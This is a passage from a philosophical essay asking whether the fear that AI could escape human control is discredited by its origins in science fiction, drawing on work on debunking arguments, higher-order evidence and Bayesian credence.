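The philosopher Roger White showed why a belief is not discredited just because it is insensitive, meaning that the person would still hold it if it were false. Suppose jurors have fingerprints, eyewitnesses, and DNA on the murder weapon that matches the defendant. They are justified in thinking him guilty, and therefore in rejecting the theory that someone framed him and planted everything. Their rejection is insensitive, because if someone had framed him that way, the evidence would look the same and they would reject the theory just as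 firmly. If insensitive beliefs were unjustified, the jurors could not justifiably reject the theory, and so could not justifiably convict. People who believe that no current AI model is hiding its intentions are in a similar position, because a model that hid them well would look the same to them. The insensitivity of their belief does not alone make it unreasonable.

A related proposal is that debunking works by showing that a belief is unsafe, meaning it could easily have been false. Darwin remarked that if people grew up in the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, which makes our moral beliefs look unsafe. Egeland offers a counterexample to the proposal, in which a girl asks her mother where babies come from. The mother has always planned to say that storks bring them, but surprises herself by telling the truth. The girl could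 very easily have ended up with a false belief, but she has learned the truth from her mother in the ordinary way, and her belief is justified.

Others say the trouble is luck. The philosopher Sharon Street argues that anyone who believes in objective moral facts must suppose that evolution steered us towards them by sheer luck. Egeland replies by imagining a world where everyone wears colour-inverting lenses from infancy. One person's lenses are faulty and invert colours twice, so she sees them correctly. He thinks her beliefs about colour are lucky but still justified, and even count as knowledge.

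This is the least convincing of his counterexamples. The woman may be justified while she knows nothing about the lenses. But once she learned that everybody wears inverting lenses, and that hers were meant to do the same, she would have good reason to doubt her eyes, even though they happened to be right, because she would know that she needed luck to be right.

### Evidence of one's own error

Perhaps a defective method is an unreliable one, as in Klement's patterns of genetic reasoning. Gabby is a counterexample to the simplest version of this view, since a random event is a very unreliable source of beliefs about apples, and she is still justified. The view also has problems in the other direction, because people sometimes have to give up beliefs that they formed well.

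In *Irrelevant Influences* (2016), Vavova imagines an experiment in which participants watch a short video and then read data on whether pets relieve the suffering of chronically ill elderly patients. One participant finds the data overwhelmingly convincing and buys her grandmother a puppy. The experimenters then email her that half the participants saw a video with hidden cues that primed them to read the data in a particular way, and that all of those participants found the data compelling. They will not say which half she was in.

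Suppose she was in the other half, read the data carefully and used a reliable method. She still can't answer the email by reasoning that pet therapy works, that she believes it does, and that she was therefore lucky enough to escape the priming. The experimenters, however, can reasonably say that they were lucky not to have been primed. It could have happened to them, but they have no reason to think it did, whereas she has a reason to put the chance that she was primed at 50 per cent.

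Vavova therefore proposes that, to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken about a claim, you should revise your confidence in it accordingly, as far as you can. "Mistaken" covers being irrational, overconfident or unreliable as well as being wrong. "Independent" means setting aside the claim itself and the arguments and evidence for it, because otherwise you could dismiss any doubt by repeating your reasons.

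The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought none of this should trouble anyone. He argued that if your evidence is good, you can count yourself lucky that your upbringing led you to appreciate it. Vavova replies that on this view you could learn that someone had hypnotised you into believing that Portland is the capital of Maine, and go on believing it as before.

Her proposal also distinguishes evidence of error from the mere possibility of error. If a friend remarks that you might both be brains in vats, you need not do anything about it. If she says she tossed a coin yesterday to decide whether to put your brain in a vat, you have much more reason to worry. The remark that someone may fear AI only because of films is usually like the first case. To make it more like the second, a critic would have to show how often films distort judgement on such matters, or that they have distorted this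 person's judgement.

### Oxford or Harvard

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, the idea that some sentences are true purely because of what their words mean while others are true because of how the world is. Those who studied at Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. He was disturbed to conclude that in some sense he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, since going there was no reason to think it sound.

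Cohen's choice of university is what philosophers call an irrelevant influence, a cause of someone's belief that has no connection with whether the belief is true. Such an influence can't be enough to make a belief irrational, because almost every belief has one. But Cohen was not foolish to worry about how he came by his belief.

Vavova asks what Cohen would think if he set aside the distinction and the arguments about it. He had chosen Oxford more or less on a whim, because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. He thought the two places equally good at training philosophers, and his years at Oxford did not change his mind. If there is a fact about the distinction, one of the two is leading its students to the wrong view, and Cohen has no independent reason to think it is Harvard. So he should be less confident. He may not conclude that Harvard is the worse place to study because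 it would have led him to deny a sound distinction, since he has reason to doubt that the distinction is sound.

Vavova then imagines a version of the story in which W. V. Quine, the leading opponent of the distinction at Harvard, was spellbinding and A. J. Ayer at Oxford was a bore. Students at Harvard would then have been more likely to follow their teacher for the wrong reasons, and Cohen could reasonably keep his belief. He could have learned about the two men's charisma without taking any view of the distinction, so it would give him an independent reason.

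White thinks Cohen's real problem is that equally intelligent people at Harvard disagree with him. But we could worry about a belief's origin even if no one disagreed, for example if we discovered that a dictator had brainwashed the whole population, or that an advertisement had swayed everyone who saw it. A society in which everyone had grown up with the same robot films could have the same problem.

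If you had grown up in a tribe that believes the earth is flat, you would believe it too. Egeland uses this example to show that contingent causes are not enough to undermine a belief, since you can still reasonably believe that the earth is round. Vavova's principle helps to explain why. You can compare the two upbringings without relying on the shape of the earth or the evidence about it. Your teachers also taught you things that you have since checked for yourself, and they worked among people who would have corrected them. A tribe that kept its children away from anyone who disagreed would be a worse source on most subjects. Cohen had no similar reason to think Harvard a worse source.

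Egeland's other example is harder. A teenager in a devout Mormon community realises that there are many religions, and that she would have been just as confident in another if she had grown up elsewhere. Apart from what her own religion teaches, she has no obvious reason to think her community is the better judge. Egeland says only that the discovery should make her pause.

The closest parallel to Cohen in the AI debate may be the influence of colleagues rather than films. Two equally able graduates take jobs, one in a research group where nearly everyone expects an AI catastrophe and the other in a department where nearly everyone finds the idea silly. A few years later, each agrees with her colleagues. If both think the two groups are equally good at research, leaving this dispute aside, both have reason to be less sure of their views.

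Vavova's principle also has a drawback. She imagines a version of Cohen whose every belief rests on the analytic/synthetic distinction. If he set the distinction aside, he would have nothing left with which to judge whether Oxford had misled him, so the principle never requires him to revise his beliefs. She accepts this because a person who can take nothing for granted can't evaluate evidence. But it means that the more thoroughly a community has shaped someone's beliefs, the less the principle requires that person to revise them, and this applies to some of the people we most want to criticise.

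### Whether one principle covers every case

Egeland concludes that no single condition makes debunking arguments succeed. His schema lists three ways in which the reason for which someone holds a belief can fail. It may not be a good reason, as when wishful thinking or brain damage produces the belief. It may be a good reason that other information has defeated, as with Carlos and the grade. Or the person may have a good reason without properly basing the belief on it, which is possible on some theories of what it means to base a belief on a reason. In his view, all debunking arguments rely on an account of why someone holds the belief.

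Egeland infers that there is no special principle for debunking partly from the fact that philosophers have not agreed on one since the Greeks. This is weak support, because they have agreed on little else in that time. Bourget and Mendelovici offer a general test. Someone loses her justification for a claim when she learns that her evidence is no more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. For example, if Alice would give Bob an A whether or not he was good, his A is no evidence that he is good. The likelihood ratio is then 1, as it was for the colleague at the station who tossed a coin. The test applies to any undercutting evidence, whether or not it concerns the origin of a belief, so Bourget and Mendelovici also deny that there is a special principle for debunking.

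Their test is clearer than its rivals and explains the counterexamples well. But neither view gives critics of the AI warnings a quick way to dismiss them. On Egeland's view, the answer depends entirely on the details of how people came to hold the belief. On their view, the critic has to show that we would have the same reasons for fear if there were no danger, which is easier to show for a film than for a test report.

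### The argument against believing in AI danger

The critics of the warnings rarely set out their argument in full. It would go like this:

1. Fiction caused the belief that AI could escape human control or do catastrophic harm, and still sustains it.
2. Fiction is unreliable on this matter.
3. Nothing else supports the belief.
4. So the belief is unjustified.

Heffernan comes closest to saying all of it, since she complains both of the idea's source and of the missing proof.

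The claim that fiction caused the belief needs evidence about particular people, because a film critic, a retired schoolteacher and Hinton may all fear AI for different reasons. Cohen could point to a pattern. The equivalent here would be finding that, among people with similar training, views on AI differ according to how much science fiction they absorbed. If a researcher says that novels led her into the field, this is good evidence about why she chose her career, but not about why she reached her conclusions. Anyone making the debunking argument also has to show that fiction still sustains the belief. If a researcher's confidence rises and falls with the results of safety tests, something other than novels is now influencing it. The history of the main ideas bears only indirectly on whether fiction caused the belief.

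Novelists and screenwriters are trying to hold an audience, not to forecast, but that alone doesn't show that fiction is unreliable about AI. A process can aim at something other than truth and still be reliable. Vavova makes this point in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision* against philosophers who argue that evolution has discredited our moral beliefs. Evolution selects for survival and not for truth, yet it has given us largely accurate beliefs about tigers and cliffs, because creatures with false beliefs about them tend to die. To discredit a belief, the debunker also has to show that what the process favours differs from what is true. For AI, this means showing that the scenarios that make good stories differ from those that are likely to happen.

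To show that a belief's origin probably led us away from the truth, we need to know something about both where the origin led us and what the truth is like. Vavova compares lacking this knowledge to being asked whether two sealed boxes contain the same sort of thing without being told anything about their contents. She argues that the debunker of morality faces a dilemma. If we may rely on some moral beliefs, such as that pain is bad, we can use them to correct whatever evolution got wrong. If we may rely on none, morality could be about anything, and we have no reason to think that evolution led us away from it. A critic faces the same problem if they say that nobody has any idea how advanced AI will behave, but that the stories about it are probably wrong.

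We may need to know something about a subject to recognise that a process for forming beliefs about it is unreliable. Vavova considers someone who tries to find out who was the nineteenth president of the United States by drawing a name from a hat containing all 45. The chance of getting it right is about 2 per cent. Even a person who knows nothing else about American politics can see that the method is unreliable, because they know that nothing connects the slip of paper to who held the office.

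A critic of the AI warnings has an easier task than a critic of morality, because the AI critic calls far fewer beliefs into doubt. We can leave open whether AI will escape control and still learn how studios choose scripts, how earlier stories about new technology compare with what happened, and whether people who have just seen a film judge risks differently. Psychologists can test the last of these, and their results are the best evidence a critic could bring.

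A source can be useful even when it gets the details wrong. Korman notes that we see the space between objects as empty, though it is usually full of gas. The perception is false, but we can reliably use it to judge where we can walk, and he calls this reliable misrepresentation. Similarly, a film could be wrong about every robot in it and still make people wary in roughly the right circumstances. Showing that any film does this would require separate evidence.

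Vavova stresses that the burden is on the debunker to give us reason to doubt our beliefs. This seems right as an answer to a challenge about origins, but it gives the believer only limited protection. Anyone who predicts human extinction within ten years should be able to give grounds for the prediction, whether or not a film influenced it. A critic can ask for those grounds without a theory about the prediction's origin.

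The claim that nothing else supports the belief is by far the hardest to establish. Gabby's belief about apples had an absurd cause but excellent support. Egeland would still allow a criticism of her, because he distinguishes having good reasons for a belief from holding it because of them. On a strict view, Gabby is entitled to believe that the apples are red but does not hold the belief in the right way. The same criticism would apply to a researcher who has read all the test reports but would be just as afraid without them, though not to anyone else who had read the same reports.

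Egeland notes that to show people do not even have good reasons available for a belief, a debunker has to know about all their reasons, not only the one they base the belief on. A critic would have to examine each argument that AI systems might escape control, along with each reported incident, and show that none gives any support. If the critic succeeded, the belief would be unjustified wherever it came from, and the claims about fiction would only explain how so many people came to hold it.

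So a critic who wants the origin of the belief to matter should argue that fiction has affected how people read the other evidence for it, which is a weaker claim than that there is no other evidence. The participant in Vavova's experiment had real data about pets and patients, and they may well have been good, but she could no longer trust her impression that they were overwhelming. Similarly, years of robot stories might have made the most alarming interpretation of genuine incident reports seem like the natural one to a researcher. If there is evidence that this happens, the researcher should become less confident and ask people whom the stories have not affected to interpret the reports. This conclusion is much weaker than "the fear is irrational", but a critic could establish it.

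### The causes of doubt

People who doubt the danger from AI also have causes for their beliefs. Some laughed at killer robots when they were young. Some work for companies that would lose money if governments restricted AI, and most don't want the world to end soon. Goldman includes wishful thinking in his list of defective methods. Freud complained that religion describes the world exactly as we are bound to wish it, and his complaint applies better to the belief that AI will be safe than to the belief that it will kill us. So if irrelevant influences discredit the warnings, it seems that they must discredit the doubts too.

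This symmetry objection is fair, but a flaw in how the other side formed its beliefs does not restore the justification the believers have lost. Philosophers trained at Harvard had the same problem as Cohen, which was no comfort to him. When both sides learn that an irrelevant influence has shaped their beliefs, each should discount what the influence contributed and see what evidence remains.

A critic may reply that the two sides are not in the same position, because a belief needs justification and the absence of belief doesn't. This is true of someone who has no opinion, but not of someone who is confident that AI will stay under control. That confidence is also a forecast about the same machines over the same period, so it needs justification too.

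The two sides may still differ in how much their influences have distorted their judgement. Vavova's example of the spellbinding professor shows how one might find out, provided the evidence is independent of the dispute. Evidence that heavy readers of science fiction are poor forecasters in general would count against the believers, and evidence that people whose income depends on an industry are poor judges of its dangers, which is plausible, would count against the doubters. Both findings could be true at once. A critic can't investigate the childhood reading of one side and ignore what shaped the other side's opinions.

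### Whether debunking defeats itself

According to Egeland, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan argued in 2015 that debunking arguments invariably defeat themselves. One way to support this is to apply the principle that beliefs with irrelevant causes are unjustified to itself. People who believe the principle also do so partly because of irrelevant causes, such as a particular teacher or a fashion in philosophy departments. If the principle is correct, then belief in it is unjustified, and nobody has reason to accept a debunking argument that relies on it.

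Turning a debunking principle against itself works if the principle is very broad, but the flat-earth case has already ruled out such principles, since they would discredit almost everything we believe. Vavova's principle is harder to turn against itself. It tells people who accept it to become less confident only if they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it, and merely having learned it from somebody is not such a reason. Someone might still find one, for example by showing that philosophers who work on debunking are unusually bad at judging such principles, and then people who accept the principle would have to reconsider it. Any principle about evidence is open to challenge in this way.

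We can only recognise an error by relying on other beliefs, so a debunker who attacks nearly everything has almost nothing left to argue from. Vavova concludes that the more of our beliefs a debunker tries to discredit, the more likely the attempt is to fail. An argument about films and AI can be narrow enough to avoid defeating itself this way, because its premises come from psychology and the history of ideas, which don't depend on robot stories.

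Some critics go further. If someone claims that nobody can think about future machines except through the stories they grew up with, the claim applies equally to people who expect ordinary tools and people who expect a revolt. A believer could also answer Heffernan's claim about unconscious motives with an equally good story, in which critics can't face the possibility of extinction and so focus on the industry's familiar wrongs instead. Neither story counts for much without independent evidence that the motive exists and has distorted someone's judgement.

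## How far confidence should fall

A critic who shows that films have made someone too afraid of AI has not yet shown how afraid that person should be. Confidence can fall a little or a lot, so calling the belief "unjustified" need not mean that the person should drop it. Yeo's *A Bayesian Analysis of Debunking Arguments in Ethics* argues that a debunker of moral beliefs can conclude only that we should lower our confidence by some amount, not that it should end up below a fixed level such as 50 per cent. The same holds for beliefs about AI, and a worked example shows how large the drop might be.

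### Taking out the films

Suppose a reader once gave a 5 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 19, to the claim that AI systems will escape human control this century. Since then she has watched many films about rebellious machines and read one serious argument for the claim. Her credence is now 40 per cent, or odds of 2 to 3, so her odds have grown by a factor of about 12.7. On reflection, she gives the argument a likelihood ratio of 4. Dividing 12.7 by 4 leaves a factor of about 3.2, which she can trace only to the films.

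odds of 1 to 19 × 4 (argument) × 3.2 (films) ≈ odds of 2 to 3

Studios would have made those films whether or not machines were going to escape control, so the films' real factor is 1. Without them, her odds are 4 to 19, a credence of about 17 per cent. Her confidence has fallen by more than half, but it is still more than three times what it was when she started.

The critic should try to estimate the factor by which the films raised a person's odds, which is 3.2 here. The 23 percentage points she has lost are a poor measure of the films' effect, because the number of points depends on how confident a person would have been without them. Someone who started at 5 per cent and saw the same films, but never read the argument, would have risen only to 14 per cent, and would lose 9 points by discounting them, although the factor is the same.

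Suppose the films also made her too lenient with the argument, and its true factor is 2. Her odds should then be 2 to 19, about 9.5 per cent. If she corrects for having counted the films as evidence but not for their effect on her reading of the argument, she will still be nearly twice as confident as she should be.

Few people could say how their confidence changed over ten years, but the calculation doesn't require them to. Yeo borrows an idea from the philosopher Marc Lange, who imagined a forecaster defending her 80 per cent confidence that it will rain and not snow tomorrow. She starts with a probability her listeners will accept, adjusts it for the barometer reading, then adjusts it for each of her other pieces of evidence in turn. If these steps don't bring her to 80 per cent, her confidence isn't justified, however she actually came by it. Someone who fears AI can justify her confidence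 in the same way, leaving out the films just as the forecaster would leave out a barometer she knew to be broken.

How far confidence should fall also varies from person to person. Yeo points out that a debunking argument affects only people who had raised their confidence because of the debunked source. Another reader might also stand at 40 per cent and have seen the same films, but have reached that figure entirely through arguments and test reports. The critic's remark about Hollywood gives that reader no reason to lower it. So whether everyone should be advised to worry less because of the films depends on how many worried people resemble the first reader, which critics have not tried to measure.

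### Why she stops at 5 per cent

As with the colleague at the station who tossed a coin, someone who discovers that her grounds are worthless should lose only the confidence those grounds had added, rather than move to fifty-fifty, as many people assume. Schoenfield (2025) gives a simple case in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*. You are 80 per cent confident that the wall in the next room is red. You go in, the wall looks red, and then you learn that your colour vision does no better than chance. You should go back to 80 per cent, or to 40 if you had started there.

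If the reader finds that both the films and the argument are worthless, her confidence returns to 5 per cent. Going to 50 would mean that losing all her reasons for worry had made her more worried.

The reader's confidence should fall below its starting point of 5 per cent only if some of her evidence counts against the claim. Fiction would count against it if studios made more films about robot revolts when no revolt was coming. If such films were twice as likely to appear in a safe world as in a dangerous one, someone who started at 5 per cent and had no other evidence should fall to odds of 1 to 38, or 2.6 per cent. But the reader also has her argument. If that argument justifies multiplying her odds by 4, the films would have to be more than four times as likely in a safe world to bring her below 5 per cent. It is hard to think of a reason why studios would behave like that.

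A bad argument can also be evidence against its conclusion. If able people had searched for decades for a reason to expect AI to escape control and had found only weak ones, that would count against the claim that it will, because they would probably have found a better reason if the claim were true. A critic could make a good argument on these grounds that her credence should be lower than 5 per cent, and the argument would have nothing to do with fiction.

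Her starting figure of 5 per cent is also open to doubt, since she may have picked up her first ideas about machines from cartoons. If childhood stories doubled her odds, she should have started at 1 to 38, and the argument, at its true factor of 2, would bring her to 2 to 38, or 5 per cent. But the stories may have lowered her odds by making the idea look silly. If they halved them, she should have started at 2 to 19, and the same argument would bring her to 17 per cent. So the influence of stories on her starting point is not a reason to lower it until someone can say whether the stories raised or lowered it.

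She may be unable to say what she would have thought without the robot stories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* compares Vavova's principle with a stricter one, which would make her revise any belief that she has no good independent reason to trust. That stricter principle quickly leads to doubting almost everything. On Vavova's principle, growing up with robot stories does not by itself require her to give up her 5 per cent estimate. She would do better to look for a starting figure that doesn't depend on those stories, such as how often warnings about other technologies have come true.

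### When the origin stops mattering

One fact screens off another when the second adds no evidence once we know the first. A skater has more reason to trust pond ice in January than in November. But once she has drilled a hole and measured the ice, she learns nothing more about her safety from the date, because the season affects her safety only through the thickness of the ice.

Yudkowsky has used this idea to explain how argument differs from authority. If a hydrology professor and a stranger in a pub each announce that a dam is about to fail, we believe the professor. If each then hands over the same calculation, and we can follow it and find it correct, the professor's advantage almost disappears. We cared who was speaking because it was a clue to whether a good calculation existed, and now we have the calculation. But after learning who believes a claim, we can still gain a great deal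 by hearing why.

The fictional origin of an idea is a clue of the same sort. For someone who has not read Turing, his citing *Erewhon* is a slight reason to suspect that he had no better support for his view. A reader who has already assessed his reasons for expecting machines to surpass us should not change that assessment on learning that he cited a novel. The critics' remark about science fiction is therefore some evidence for people who have only heard that others are afraid, but very little for people who have examined the case.

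Seeing the argument for a claim seldom makes its source completely irrelevant. Readers must be competent to follow the argument, and people are poor judges of when they are. Someone with thirty years' experience also knows which objections a newcomer has left out, so the speaker's identity still matters a little even after we have seen the reasoning. An origin in fiction matters for a similar reason. Novelists leave out dull facts that would spoil the plot, such as who pays the electricity bill, and an argument taken from a novel may lack them too. Once we have looked for the missing facts, the fictional origin no longer matters.

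If a reader knew how strong an argument really was, its origin would give her no further evidence about whether its conclusion is true. But she knows only how strong the argument seems to her, and if the films have affected that, reading it carefully will not remove their influence.

### Doubting one's own judgement

Philosophers call evidence of this kind higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well someone has judged, or can judge, her other evidence. Their standard example is Aisha, a pilot flying a small plane who wonders whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She knows that her gauges and maps strongly support one answer or the other, and she correctly calculates that she has enough. Then she notices that she is high enough for the thin air to cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs people's reasoning while leaving them feeling clear-headed. Pilots who do such calculations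 at this height get the right answer only half the time. Her altitude has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank, but most people think she should become much less confident in her answer.

This differs from ordinary undercutting evidence. Someone who learns that a red lamp is shining on a wall can still say that she reasoned correctly from what she saw, whereas Aisha has to wonder whether her readings ever supported her conclusion. A reader who learns that films make people lenient towards alarming arguments is in Aisha's position regarding the argument, but regarding the films themselves she has only ordinary undercutting evidence.

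Hypoxia would impair any calculation, whatever its result, but robot films push people towards believing that AI is dangerous. *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence* has a closer parallel in a detective who is disposed to think the butler innocent because they are friends. The friendship is a reason for the detective to look again after concluding that the butler is innocent, but not after concluding that he is guilty. In the second case it may even be a reason for extra confidence. Likewise, a devoted fan of robot films who finds the argument for AI danger weak has no reason, on account of the films, to distrust that verdict.

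Some philosophers deny that Aisha should lower her confidence at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Maria Lasonen-Aarnio argues that no satisfactory set of rules could require her to. If a rule such as "believe what your evidence supports" stops applying whenever someone doubts her own reasoning, then whatever rule replaces it must stop applying when she has further doubts. Either this goes on for ever or we reach a rule that no doubt can defeat, and if we can accept that rule, we could have accepted the first one. On her view, Aisha should remain confident about the fuel while believing that her evidence probably does not support that confidence. Others say she should dismiss the warning.

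Sophie Horowitz objects that a pilot who reasoned in the first way many times could check her answers against her own conclusions, find that she had an excellent record, and decide that she was immune to hypoxia. It also seems reckless for Aisha to rely on the calculation and fly passengers across the Pacific. For anyone who has to act on her credence, as people do when they vote or choose a career because of AI, I think this consideration outweighs the difficulty of writing the rule down.

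The philosophers who resist are still right about the argument itself. If it deserves a factor of 4, the films one reader has watched don't make it any weaker. David Christensen points out that Aisha's lack of oxygen gives someone looking at the same charts on the ground no reason to doubt them. A reader who worries that she is too lenient can therefore ask someone who has never cared for science fiction to assess the argument, and that person's estimate needs no correction for films.

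Higher-order evidence also fits awkwardly with Bayes' rule, as Schoenfield explains. Before take-off, an ideally rational pilot would already have a view of how likely she was to have enough fuel given each reading, and would regard the later state of her brain as irrelevant to that. If she simply follows the rule, she will ignore the hypoxia. One solution is to treat her own reasoning as an instrument, like a thermometer, whose reading is "the evidence supports enough fuel". When she learns that the instrument works no better than chance, she returns to the confidence she had before she reasoned.

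Schoenfield shows that this cannot be quite right as an account of perfect rationality. For the reading to make a difference, the pilot must start out unsure what the gauges support. But if she is rationally unsure, the gauges don't support either answer, and a pilot who understood this would never judge that they did. Schoenfield instead distinguishes the credence a person would report within about five seconds from the one she would reach after long thought. Normally the person defers to her slow credence as to an expert when forming the quick one, but she stops deferring when something has impaired her thinking. Schoenfield presents this only as a description of what she does when she gives up a belief for such a reason. That is enough for the reader in our example, who is not perfectly rational and only wants to know what to do about her 17 per cent.

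The usual suggestion is that someone unsure what her evidence supports should average the credences that might be right, weighting each by how likely she thinks it is to be right. Suppose the reader thinks it equally likely that the argument deserves its factor of 4 and that it is worthless. Her credence would be 17 per cent in the first case and 5 per cent in the second, so the average is about 11 per cent. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes unusual cases in which this rule goes wrong, but none of them resembles hers. The bigger problem is choosing the weights. Hypoxia researchers could tell Aisha that pilots at her altitude are right half the time, but the reader would need a comparable measurement of how films affect people's judgement of arguments.

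Without one, she may do best to follow Yarandi's *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* (2023), which argues that learning of an irrelevant influence is often a reason to check a belief but not yet a reason to abandon it. In his example, Jane has studied historical documents in a library and then hears that a forger has replaced papers in one of the city's 800 libraries. This gives her little reason to doubt her conclusions, but it makes it sensible to call her library. The receptionist tells her that forgeries had replaced more than nine-tenths of the documents there before Jane started work. Now she must give up her conclusions. Yarandi thinks that Jane would have done nothing wrong by not calling.

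"You only think that because of films" is normally like the first piece of news. Yarandi writes about beliefs that a person either keeps or gives up, which leaves no room for a small adjustment. A person with credences can lower her confidence slightly and also look for more evidence. If the receptionist had refused to answer, Jane could have looked for similar documents in other libraries, and if she had found them, it would no longer have mattered whether the first ones were forged. The reader can likewise look for grounds that do not depend on the argument she may have misjudged.

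### Which possibilities come to mind

Films may also have led her to consider this claim in the first place. In *Privileging The Hypothesis*, Yudkowsky and Nesov describe the fallacy of singling out a hypothesis without enough evidence to justify it. In their example, someone is murdered in a town of a million people, and a detective with few or no clues suggests that the police consider one resident, Mortimer Snodgrass. Nothing rules him out. Suppose one resident in ten is left-handed, including Snodgrass, and a witness reports that the killer was left-handed. The police may feel they are closing in on him, but his chance of being guilty has risen only from one in a million to one in 100,000. The other 99,999 left-handed residents, whom nobody has mentioned, fit the clue equally well.

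Fiction could distort thinking about AI by drawing attention to one possibility among several. Advanced systems might escape control, or they might obey a few people who use them to rule everyone else. People might hand over decisions one at a time until nobody remembers how to make them. The systems might also turn out useful and dull. Films dwell on the first possibility because it has a villain and a battle. When a model then disobeys an instruction, someone who has only considered a revolt takes it as a sign of one, although badly written software may explain it equally well.

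None of this makes a revolt less likely. Snodgrass came up by accident, but he is still exactly as likely to be the killer as any other left-handed resident. The detective misdirected the police's attention, and their confidence is distorted only because they forgot the alternatives. They can correct it by listing the alternatives and asking how well each fits the clue. If a second witness saw Snodgrass with the knife, it would no longer matter why anyone first thought of him.

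The comparison with a single resident of the town fits a detailed scenario better than the broad claim that AI systems could escape control, which is more like a whole district. Attention also matters apart from confidence, since a government that prepares only for AI systems that rebel may neglect the few people who would use obedient ones to rule. Sceptics can make the same mistake when they show that the plot of *The Terminator* is absurd and think they have answered every way control could fail.

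### The record of failed doomsdays

Another common argument for lowering confidence resembles the charge about science fiction but rests on past predictions. It holds that people have often predicted technology would ruin the world, and the world is still here, so we should discount the latest prediction. In *the doomers were right*, algon33 describes a version that runs from Socrates' worry that books would weaken the memory to fears about coffee shops and television, and notes that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has compared fears of AI doom to fears about coffee.

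Doubting a warning because similar warnings proved false is an induction from a class of claims, and it would apply equally to a warning that began in a laboratory. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) uses this induction when it lists nuclear war, pollution and resource exhaustion, overpopulation, and global warming as predicted catastrophes that have not happened. It turns to genetic reasoning when it remarks that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply" and looks for a common cause of such beliefs. It concedes that each prediction has its own reasons, which we should judge separately.

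A track record is a reasonable basis for a starting credence. Laplace proposed a simple way to estimate one: add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then take the proportion of successes. After four failures and no successes, the next warning has a 1 in 6 chance of being right. After twenty failures, the chance is 1 in 22, a little under 5 per cent. The rule is crude and assumes that the warnings are alike, but it shows that a short list of failures cannot justify dismissing a warning outright, since a credence of one in a thousand would take 998 failures.

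The result depends heavily on what goes on the list. If it includes every worry about something new, coffee and television belong on it, but so does leaded petrol, which did poison people. If it includes only predictions that technology would destroy civilisation, the successes drop out, along with most of the cases. Some of the rest are hard to score. Palladium dates the first popular fear of this kind to the aftermath of the First World War, when writers all over the West expected ever more powerful weapons to destroy civilisation. Some correctly predicted the bombing of cities, but civilisation survived. The fear also led statesmen to found the League of Nations and to limit warships by treaty. When people act on a warning and the disaster does not come, we can't tell from the outcome alone whether the warning was foolish or useful. Two of the dooms on Palladium's list, nuclear war and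 climate change, could still happen, so it is too early to count them as failed predictions.

Schliesser (2026), in *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*, chooses a narrower class, the apocalyptic fears of scientifically literate people. These include fears of nuclear weapons, climate change and AI, and the fear, after Newton published the *Principia*, that the solar system was unstable and planets might collide. He admits that the sample is small. The astronomical fear subsided because mathematicians worked on the problem and found the solar system more stable than anyone had hoped, not because someone listed earlier prophecies that had failed. Schliesser doubts that any facts we are likely to discover could calm the fear of AI in the same way, partly because people cannot follow the steps inside modern AI systems quickly enough to catch a threat as it forms. That may be too pessimistic,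 since researchers can at least test how the systems behave.

Any list of failed extinction warnings is also written by survivors. Imagine 1,000 worlds that each face ten warnings of extinction, each with a 10 per cent chance of coming true. About 350 worlds survive, and in each of them a historian counts ten warnings and ten failures. If the chance is only 1 per cent, about 900 worlds survive, and their historians count exactly the same. If we treat our survival as ordinary evidence, it favours the safer kind of world by a factor of about 2.6. If we allow for the fact that we could not have observed anything else, it may not favour either, and philosophers disagree about which approach is correct. The problem arises only for extinction, because people survive lesser catastrophes and record them. But a critic who relies on that record instead must count the plagues and wars that did happen.

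The reader at 17 per cent should account for failed doomsday predictions in her starting figure. If she chose 5 per cent because most such warnings have come to nothing, she has already allowed for the coffee warning, and hearing about it again should not lower her credence further.

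## How stories can mislead judgement about the future

The debunking argument depends on evidence that fiction is an unreliable source of beliefs about AI, and a reader who wants to correct for the films she has seen needs to know how they distort judgement. Grba's remark that writers tailor science fiction as drama suggests that one cause is selection. Writers discard plots that would bore people, producers buy a few of the rest, and audiences decide which of those get sequels. At each stage, people choose stories that hold attention and rarely consider whether the events are likely.

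*Position* (2024), a paper about unscientific claims for AI, cites a study of the 134 most highly rated science-fiction films on IMDb. Of the 108 AI robots in the study, 74 had a humanoid shape, and 68 of those could interact at almost a human level. The films also tended to share a plot in which people treat self-aware machines as inferior, the machines want to survive, and the resulting conflict threatens humanity. An actor has to play the robot and an audience has to follow its feelings, so we should expect films to contain humanlike robots whatever real AI systems turn out to be like, and the systems that have alarmed researchers this year are programs without bodies.

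### Good-story bias

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) describes a "good-story bias", the tendency to find a scenario likely because it would make a good story, in *Existential Risks*, a survey of the ways in which humanity might destroy itself or permanently ruin its prospects. Much of what people hear about the future is fiction. Bostrom argues that if television, films and novels shape people's intuitions about which futures are plausible, scenarios that make good stories will seem more familiar, and therefore more real, than equally likely scenarios that don't.

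Bostrom asks when the reader last saw a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and no other civilisation to replace it. He thinks this may be much more probable than human heroes repelling an invasion of robot warriors, but "it wouldn't be much fun to watch". Someone who has seen many films about invasions and none about sudden extinction may dismiss sudden extinction as far-fetched. If this bias exists, Bostrom says, we may want to raise our credence in boring hypotheses and lower it in dramatic ones. We would then give more probability to the disasters that make the dullest stories, and might raise our estimate of the overall probability of existential disaster.

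The first person to describe the bias thought that correcting for it might make us more worried. In the same paper he says it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, a figure he calls his subjective opinion and bases on other arguments as well. He only supposes that fiction shapes our intuitions, describes research on how people perceive risk as "rather messy", and warns that even firm evidence of bias about personal risks would not easily carry over to judgements about the survival of the species.

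### Fictional evidence

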